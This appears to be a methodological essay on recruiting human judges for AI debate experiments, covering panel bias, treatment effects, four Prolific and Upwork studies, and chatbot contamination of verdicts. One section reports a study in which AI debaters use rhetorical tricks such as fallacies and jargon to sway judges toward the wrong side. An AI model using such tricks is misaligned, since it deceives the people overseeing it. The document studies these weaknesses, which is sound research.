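A level is how common an opinion or a correct answer is in a group, and an effect is how much a treatment changes that level. Support in the assembly for encouraging national pride rose from 42% before deliberation to 57% afterwards. Suppose a more liberal online sample had started at 32% and risen to 47%. The effect would be the same 15-point rise, but only the assembly would have ended with a majority in favour.

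Nobody can check the real levels of support this way, because the online groups did not all discuss the assembly's nine questions. In the assembly itself, support for making it easier to enter the country to seek asylum rose from 39% to 51% after deliberation, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. An organiser who wanted to know what the public thinks about asylum would therefore need to recruit a representative sample and decide whether to ask them before or after they deliberate.

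*Online panels in social science research* reports whether participants in several samples would approve of sacrificing one person to save five in the trolley dilemma. In the classic version, a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the trolley's path. One of the samples came from Prime Panels, which draws on many opt-in panels and had screened its participants for attention.

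| Sample | Yes, classic | Yes, footbridge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 78.2% | 30.5% | 47.7 points |
| Mechanical Turk, new to the dilemma | 85.5% | 34.4% | 51.1 points |
| Prime Panels, passed screening | 89.3% | 31.4% | 57.9 points |
| Prime Panels, failed screening | 79.8% | 37.8% | 42.0 points |

The change of scenario had a large effect in every sample, although approval of the classic version varied by 11 points. The effect was smallest among people who had failed the screening. If the two Prime Panels groups differed only because some people who failed gave answers unrelated to the scenario, those people would make up about 27% of the group that failed. None of these samples was drawn at random, so the figures illustrate the distinction but cannot show how crowdworkers compare with the public.

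### When an effect carries over

The arithmetic of volunteering covers effects as well as opinions. Let q again be a person's probability of joining the panel, and let t be the change that the treatment would cause in that person. The panel's average effect then differs from the population's by:

bias in the effect = covariance(q, t) ÷ average(q)

If the treatment changes everybody by the same amount, the covariance is zero however unrepresentative the panel is. It is also zero if the effect varies between people but is unrelated to who joins. An opinion survey lacks this protection because it has no second group, unrepresentative in the same ways, whose answers can be subtracted.

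In a hypothetical example, frequent chatbot users make up 30% of the public and 60% of an online panel. When people answer factual questions with a single adviser, 70% of these users and 50% of other people choose the correct answer. The table shows two possible results for debate.

| | Chatbot users | Others | Public | Online panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 70% | 50% | 56% | 62% |
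| Debate, same effect on everyone | 80% | 60% | 66% | 72% |
| Debate, different effects | 90% | 40% | 55% | 70% |

In the first case, debate raises accuracy by 10 points for both the public and the panel. The panel overstates the public's accuracy by six points under either method, so the error cancels when one method's accuracy is subtracted from the other's. In the second case, debate raises chatbot users' accuracy by 20 points but confuses everyone else, lowering their accuracy by 10. A researcher using the panel would report an eight-point gain, although debate would lower the public's accuracy by one point.

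A researcher who had recorded chatbot use could correct the second result by estimating the effect in each group and weighting each estimate by the group's share of the population, which gives 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1. As with opinions, this weighting fails if nobody measured the trait that matters.

Baseline accuracy can also limit the size of an effect. If 95% of a well-informed panel already chose correctly with a single adviser, debate could raise the panel's accuracy by at most five points, even if it would raise the public's by 15.

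### Survey experiments on random and opt-in samples

Political scientists have tested how often real experiments resemble the first case. *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments* (Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues, 2015) compared the results of 20 experiments run on both Mechanical Turk and national probability samples. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.75, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Krupnikov and Levine (2014) found weaker agreement when they expected a treatment to affect some groups more than others. In their work, the correlation between Mechanical Turk and a YouGov sample was 0.41.

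Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, then asked why the average effects agreed. They reanalysed 27 pairs of experiments with 101,745 responses in total. Each pair had an original on a nationally representative American sample and a repetition on Mechanical Turk. Most of the originals used a probability panel that gives internet access to members who lack it. The experiments mainly tested how information or wording changes social and political attitudes, so they are closer to debate than experiments on reaction times are.

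Coppock and colleagues estimated the effects separately for 16 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party. This gave 393 comparisons between the original and the repetition:

- In 59 comparisons (15%), the two effects differed significantly. Chance alone would produce about 20 such differences.
- In none did the two samples show significant effects in opposite directions.
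- Of the 156 effects that were significant in the original, 118 were also significant on Mechanical Turk.

They also fitted a line relating the original effects to the repeated ones for each group, correcting for sampling error in both. A slope of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The slopes ran from 0.71 for liberals to 1.01 for moderates, and 15 of the 16 were below 1. This suggests that effects tended to be somewhat larger on Mechanical Turk, but the evidence is weak because the groups overlap and only the range for conservatives excluded 1.

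Within a single experiment, however, the groups that responded most in the original were usually not the ones that responded most on Mechanical Turk. Coppock and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent differences between groups were small or due to chance, and that the averages agreed because the treatments affected nearly everybody about equally. A debate researcher who uses crowdworkers should therefore be more cautious about reporting differences in how much debate helps each group than about reporting its average effect.

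Coppock and colleagues acknowledge limits to this evidence. Many of the groups were small, so the tests could have missed moderate differences. They had to reduce race to two categories and could study only the traits that most of the experiments had recorded, which did not include attention or experience with AI. All the experiments took place online with Americans. Still, many came from a programme that runs experiments for researchers whether or not they later publish the results, which reduces the risk that only the successful ones were available to repeat. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) shows that researchers still take this literature to mean that convenience samples often recover similar effects even when their members differ from the population.

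### The dispute over differences between panels

Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023) found much less stability. Their study, published in a journal as *Exposing omitted moderators* (2024), compared ten online panels and one student sample in a laboratory. According to an abstract of the work, *Using Cognitive Variables to Explain Why Effect Sizes Differ*, effects differed greatly between samples across five preregistered studies with more than 11,000 participants. Participants' attentiveness, experience, general knowledge and ability to reason about new problems helped explain the differences.

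Researchers rarely measure these traits and demographic quotas do not balance them, yet debate judges use them. Debate may help people a lot if they read both sides closely and can follow a rebuttal, but not at all if they skim. An effect measured on Prolific's unusually attentive participants could therefore be larger than the effect on the public.

*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister et al., 2024) gives a more reassuring result. In experiments that many teams had repeated, effects varied relatively little between populations and much more with the design of the experiment and the method of analysis. The paper advises caution because it covered few studies and its estimates were very uncertain.

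Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson (2025), in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, objected that this made generalisation look easier than it is, because similar samples provide little evidence of how much an effect could vary. In *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al*, Holzmeister and colleagues conceded that the experiments they had pooled mostly came from rich Western countries. But they argued that their critics had picked experiments likely to have large effects and had deliberately chosen varied samples, both of which would increase the differences. They also criticised departures from the preregistered plan, including the addition of the student sample. Excluding everyone who failed either of two attention checks, as the plan specified, would have cut one study from 6,438 participants to 4,037.

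Deliberately varied samples help test whether crowdworkers can replace citizens, because the two groups differ. However, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues compared commercial panels and students with each other, not with people drawn by lot. The 27 pairs come closer to comparing crowdworkers with representative citizens, though their treatments were simpler than a debate. Holzmeister and colleagues' finding about design also suggests that an effect found in one debate format may not carry over to another, even with identical judges.

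### Which claims about debate are effects

Some claims are about effects, such as the claim that people judge more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, or that longer debates or group discussion improve their judgments. Crowdworkers can provide good evidence for such claims if researchers randomly assign them to the conditions and have reason to think the benefit does not depend much on who takes part.

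An online panel's errors do not cancel in claims about a level, such as "the public prefers answer A" or "judges are right 80% of the time". The same applies when developers train a model on a panel's verdicts. If they reward whichever answer most judges chose, the model learns from the level, and a panel with unusual values will teach it those values even if debate helps every judge equally.

Some claims combine the two. To say that a debate moved the public from opposing a policy to supporting it, a researcher has to know what level of support the public started from and how far it moved. A 12-point shift, for example, produces a new majority if support started at 39% but not if it started at 30%.

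A researcher could test directly whether debate has the same effect on crowdworkers and on people invited at random by assigning half of each sample to debate and half to a single adviser. Detecting a gap between the two effects that is as large as the effect itself takes about four times as many participants as detecting the effect in one sample, because the gap combines the sampling error of four groups instead of two. A gap half that size takes about 16 times as many. A small pilot with randomly invited judges could reveal a complete reversal of the effect, but it could easily miss a benefit half as large among the public.

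## Debate experiments that used paid online judges

Four recent studies tested AI debate, or simpler related methods, with judges hired online. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* and Carro and colleagues compared debate with consultancy. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks sway debate judges. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people checking answers they knew came from an AI system.

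| Study | Source and filters | Judges kept | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Prolific; US residents, proficient in English, for or against Covid-19 vaccines | 68 of 650 for consultancy, 51 of those for debate | About $16 an hour for the screening survey |
| Carro and colleagues | Prolific; English as first language, approval rate of 95% | 507 of about 690 | £10.40 to £19.63 an hour, depending on the condition |
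| Liu and colleagues | Prolific; fluent English, approval rate of 100% | 369 of 400 | $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Prolific; approval rate of at least 97%, desktop or laptop | 192 | £18.16 for about an hour |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers; based in the UK, did well on a trial task | 106 | $17.50 a question, plus bonuses |

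### What an approval rate selects

Three of the five samples required judges to have a minimum approval rate, ranging from 95% to 100%. Under Prolific's current rules, a sample filtered this way can't also be matched to the census.

Requiring a 100% approval rate can work against experienced workers. Suppose researchers wrongly reject one careful submission in 500, and the platform counts every rejection. Someone with 20 careful submissions has a 96% chance of a perfect record, but someone with 500 has only a 37% chance, so the filter would exclude most careful workers with that much experience. A 95% threshold allows occasional rejections but excludes few people.

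None of these thresholds does much to keep out people who use chatbots. A researcher who approves work based on its quality will tend to approve LLM-assisted answers, which often score higher than unassisted ones.

Liu and colleagues used the strictest filter, and their sample was also the least like the public of any one country. The 400 participants came from 35 countries, with the most from the United Kingdom, South Africa and Egypt. Their average age was 32, and only six were 65 or older.

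### Debate against a single adviser

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested whether debate helps people who already have firm opinions. The researchers shortlisted 158 of the 650 people who completed a survey about Covid-19, based on clear, consistent answers and demographic balance. They kept 68 after checking how long people had taken and how thorough they had been. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

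Each judge saw a claim, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, and decided whether it was true. The judge then questioned either a single AI adviser, which argued for the correct answer half the time, or two AI debaters on opposite sides. Judges could not look at the sources the AI systems cited. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind, and both kinds took about 11 minutes per session.

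| Judges | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |

Much of debate's ten-point advantage came from consultancy misleading mainstream judges. When a mainstream judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time.

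The comparison is flawed because the two groups of judges differed. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. If those people were also better judges, debate would have looked better than consultancy even if the format made no difference.

Judging by a rough calculation, selection probably explains some of debate's advantage but not all of it. Suppose every judge did the same number of consultancy sessions, and the 17 who were left out scored 50%, the result of always believing the adviser. The remaining 51 would then have averaged 63.3% in consultancy, and their advantage from debate would be 6.8 points instead of 10.1. To explain the whole gap, the 17 would have had to score about 30%, which is much worse than guessing.

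Practice is harder to rule out, because the 51 judges had spent over an hour, on average, questioning an AI adviser about Covid-19 before their first debate and may have learned what to ask. The researchers could have avoided both problems by giving every judge both debate and consultancy sessions in random order. Comparing the 51 judges' debate scores with their own consultancy scores would be simpler, but it would remove the effect of selection but not of practice.

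The researchers acknowledge that their judges do not represent the US population. Recruitment excluded people with mixed or weak views on Covid-19 and set the share of sceptics at half. That share affects the average because debate's advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. If 80% of the public held mainstream views, the weighted average would be 13.1 points. But the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so this correction is uncertain. The study is reasonable evidence that debate beats a single adviser for articulate people with firm views, but it is a poor guide to how accurate the public would be.

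Carro and colleagues avoided practice effects by letting each person judge only once. Their main result comes from 92 of the 507 participants. Before reading the debate, 38 of the 92 (41.3%) chose the correct statement, and afterwards 53 (57.6%) did. Nineteen people changed to the correct statement and four changed away from it. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, correct answers fell from 41 to 39, although average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

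The samples were small, so the comparison between the two conditions is less certain than the improvement within the debate group. Final accuracy was about nine points higher after debate than after consultancy, but the standard error of that difference is nearly eight points. Pay also differed, averaging £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy. The higher pay may have attracted more careful people or made them try harder.

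Carro and colleagues removed about 180 participants across all conditions. Some had failed an attention check or finished too quickly. The researchers also wanted about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had ever captured an image of a black hole, so they randomly removed others from whichever group was too large.

As in the Covid-19 study, this balance affects the average gain. Judges who began with the false belief gained 24.4 points from debate, and the others gained 8.5. If 80% of the public began with the true belief, the same gains would average 11.7 points instead of 16.3. The experiment supports the claim that debate can correct mistaken beliefs about unfamiliar science, but the average benefit depends on how many people are mistaken at the start.

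Two earlier experiments, by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, also found that debate helped judges. In both, the debaters could read a text that the judges could not see.

AI judges had mixed results in Carro and colleagues' experiments. Without any instruction about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after it read the debates, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. The models already knew most of the answers, so they had much less room to improve than the human judges.

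Carro and colleagues also tested two ways of turning individual judgments into a group decision. They sorted 216 participants who had judged alone into groups of three who had read the same debate, and took each group's majority verdict. These verdicts were 43.1% accurate before the debate and 62.5% accurate after. In a separate condition, participants discussed the debate in an online chat, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after. Because the chats were short, they provide little evidence about an assembly that deliberates for days.

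### Careful judges who were still misled

Liu and colleagues used debates about four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The judges read only the debate, not the story. In most versions, one side used one of four rhetorical tricks: building its case around facts the judge had read first, padding its argument with extra detail, reasoning fallaciously, or using technical jargon. The side using the trick was right in some debates and wrong in others, so the researchers could separate the effect of the trick from that of the truth.

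When the first speaker used a trick, 66.9% of judges sided with that speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one. Half the difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average effect of a trick in favour of the side using it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the separate tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

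The figure covers only tricks that passed a screening test. Liu and colleagues tried each altered debate on six language models and kept it only if the trick won over at least one model and turned none against the side using it. Unscreened tricks might have a weaker effect on people.

Speaking order had a larger effect than the tricks. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second, so about 61% of all judges chose the first speaker. A panel that always heard the same side first could therefore clearly favor that side even if both cases were equally good. Carro and colleagues guarded against this by producing each debate in both orders.

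These judges had perfect approval ratings, had passed a comprehension test and could earn a bonus for the right answer, so they were not especially careless. Those who said they were familiar with a particular kind of bias were just as likely to follow it as the other judges. A clean work record therefore does not protect a judge from these tricks, but the sample can't be used to estimate how strongly the tricks would affect the public of any country.

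Recchia and colleagues studied judges who already knew which answer the AI system preferred, a situation that debate is partly meant to avoid. In their first study, each participant answered four hard questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, after chatting with GPT-3.5. Participants knew that the model was usually right, and it answered three of the four questions correctly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate.

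People who read both arguments reached 73% accuracy and the others 69%, but those who read both did not improve significantly more than the others. The model alone scored 75%. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more likely to get the right answer. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result is promising but needs repeating.

Recchia and colleagues suspected that people on Prolific might lack commitment and time. For their second study, they hired freelancers who had done a trial task well and gave them 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. One group also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4, but the list did not help.

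Participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. The same happened in a second wave, which paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Both groups finished at 73–74% accuracy, about the same as ten people who worked without the model's answer. This study tested consultancy rather than debate, but it suggests that paying more and choosing more committed people would not solve every problem with crowdworkers. It would also be expensive, since a thousand verdicts would cost $17,500 at the freelancers' basic rate, compared with $4,500 at the rate Liu and colleagues paid.

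The second study also shows how easily researchers can lose track of who is judging. At least one freelancer passed the work to somebody else, which the rules allowed. This does little harm when researchers only want correct answers, but it would defeat the purpose of selecting members for a panel whose verdict gets its authority from who they are.

### Measures against chatbots

The second study by Recchia and colleagues had the strongest safeguards of the five. Participants had to record their screens while they did their research and were told not to use generative AI. A recording would miss a chatbot used on a phone, but it would catch one used on the recorded screen, which is the most convenient way to cheat. In their first study, the researchers read 72 conversations in which people had reached the right answer although the model's own answer was wrong, and found one participant who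 had broken the guidelines by asking an outside source. Because this review covered only successful answers, it cannot be used to estimate how many people did the same.

Carro and colleagues told participants not to consult the internet, chatbots, books or any other outside source. Their description of the procedure includes no way to detect people who ignored this instruction. A chatbot could also have answered the attention check, which asked about an undisputed point in the debate.

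Liu and colleagues describe no measures against chatbot use in their experiment, but they do describe several against skimming. Judges had to open each turn of the debate in order and wait for a timer, and the researchers excluded 29 people who read faster than 400 words a minute. The reading-speed check might have caught someone who copied the text into a chatbot and hurried on, but not someone who read the chatbot's opinion while the timer ran.

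*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* likewise mentions no such measure in its account of recruitment and procedure. Its judges had more reason than the others to use a chatbot, because they had to write at least 50 characters in every round and justify their final decision. The researchers also picked the debate judges partly for well-expressed reasoning, which chatbots produce easily, so this step could have favoured people who used one. Nothing in the results shows that it did, and the lack of a safeguard doesn't show that any judge cheated.

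### An illustration of what contamination could do

Nobody knows how many of these judges consulted a chatbot, but Carro and colleagues' published results make it possible to work out what would have happened if some had. The following figures are illustrative, not estimates of what took place.

Suppose a share f of the judges copied a chatbot's answers both before and after the debate, and the rest judged for themselves. If debate changes the chatbot's accuracy by g points, then:

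measured gain = (1 − f) × 16.3 + f × g

For Claude Sonnet 4, g is −6.3. At the 9% rate from the keystroke study, the measured gain would be 0.91 × 16.3 − 0.09 × 6.3, or about 14.3 points. At 30%, close to the rate on the summarising task, it would be about 9.5 points. The people who judged for themselves gain 16.3 points in both cases.

The direction of the error depends on which model people use and when they use it. Someone might answer the first question without a chatbot, because it is quick, and use one only after seeing several hundred words of debate. Their accuracy would appear to rise from 41.3% to 78.9%, and the researcher would attribute the improvement to the debate.

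| Share of judges using a chatbot | Claude Sonnet 4 for both answers | GPT-5.2 for both answers | Claude Sonnet 4 for the final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.3 points | 16.3 points | 16.3 points |
| 9% | 14.3 points | 15.3 points | 18.2 points |
| 30% | 9.5 points | 13.1 points | 22.7 points |

Contamination could also have exaggerated the effect of the rhetorical tricks. In Liu and colleagues' table of model verdicts, the tricks changed 97 of 384 verdicts, or about 25%. The researchers had selected the debates for their effect on these models, which inflated the figure. But if 30% of a panel had copied such models and the rest had moved by 8.6 points, the measured shift would have been 13.6 points.

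On factual questions, judges' use of AI may be detectable from their accuracy. If 30% of the judges had used Claude Sonnet 4 from the start, 54% of first answers would have been correct instead of 41%. A researcher who had chosen obscure topics might find that suspiciously high for members of the public. If each judge answered enough questions, the researcher could also identify individuals who knew too much.

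### The same error on a question of value

All four studies used questions with correct answers. Carro and colleagues considered adding subjective ones but left them for a separate paper, because a change of opinion would not show that anyone's judgment had improved. The experiments therefore did not test subjective questions, for which the case for a citizen panel is strongest.

On a value question, the gain in the formula is a shift of opinion. Suppose a debate moves human judges 16.3 points towards one side and a chatbot 6.3 points the other way. With 30% contamination, the researcher sees a shift of 9.5 points and concludes that the debate was moderately persuasive. The researcher can't detect the contamination from judges' answers before the debate, because no level of initial support for a policy is suspiciously high, whereas a crowd's knowledge of nuclear fusion can be.

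Judges who copy a chatbot's answers can change a panel's verdicts without changing its accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, GPT-4o judged the same claims as the human judges after debates and was right 69.8% of the time, compared with their 70.1%. Yet it agreed with the human judge in only 67.9% of cases. If 30% of the judges had copied it, nearly one verdict in ten would have been different. The panel's accuracy would have stayed at about 70%, so the accuracy score would not have revealed the copying.

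Those changes largely cancel out on a factual question, as some correct answers become wrong and some wrong ones become correct. But they could all favour the same side on a value question, because a model may lean consistently towards, say, caution or individual choice. If the same 9.6% of verdicts all changed in one direction, a 58–42 majority for a policy would become a 48–52 defeat.

Researchers also can't pay judges a bonus for the correct answer to a moral dilemma, as Liu and colleagues could for naming the real culprit. Paying judges to agree with the majority would encourage them to guess what other people think, and they could conveniently use a chatbot to do that.

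Some experiments would still work without an answer key. Liu and colleagues' design requires only a random choice of which side gets the trick, so it could measure how much rhetoric sways judges on a question of value. To look for contamination, researchers could recruit people who agree to have their screens recorded, then record a random half. A difference in verdicts between the halves would suggest that people judge differently when unobserved, perhaps because some of them use a chatbot. At 30% contamination, verdicts would shift by nearly ten points in the worst case, and about 400 judges in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference. At 9%, the worst-case shift would be about three points, and the test would need more than 4,000 judges in each half.
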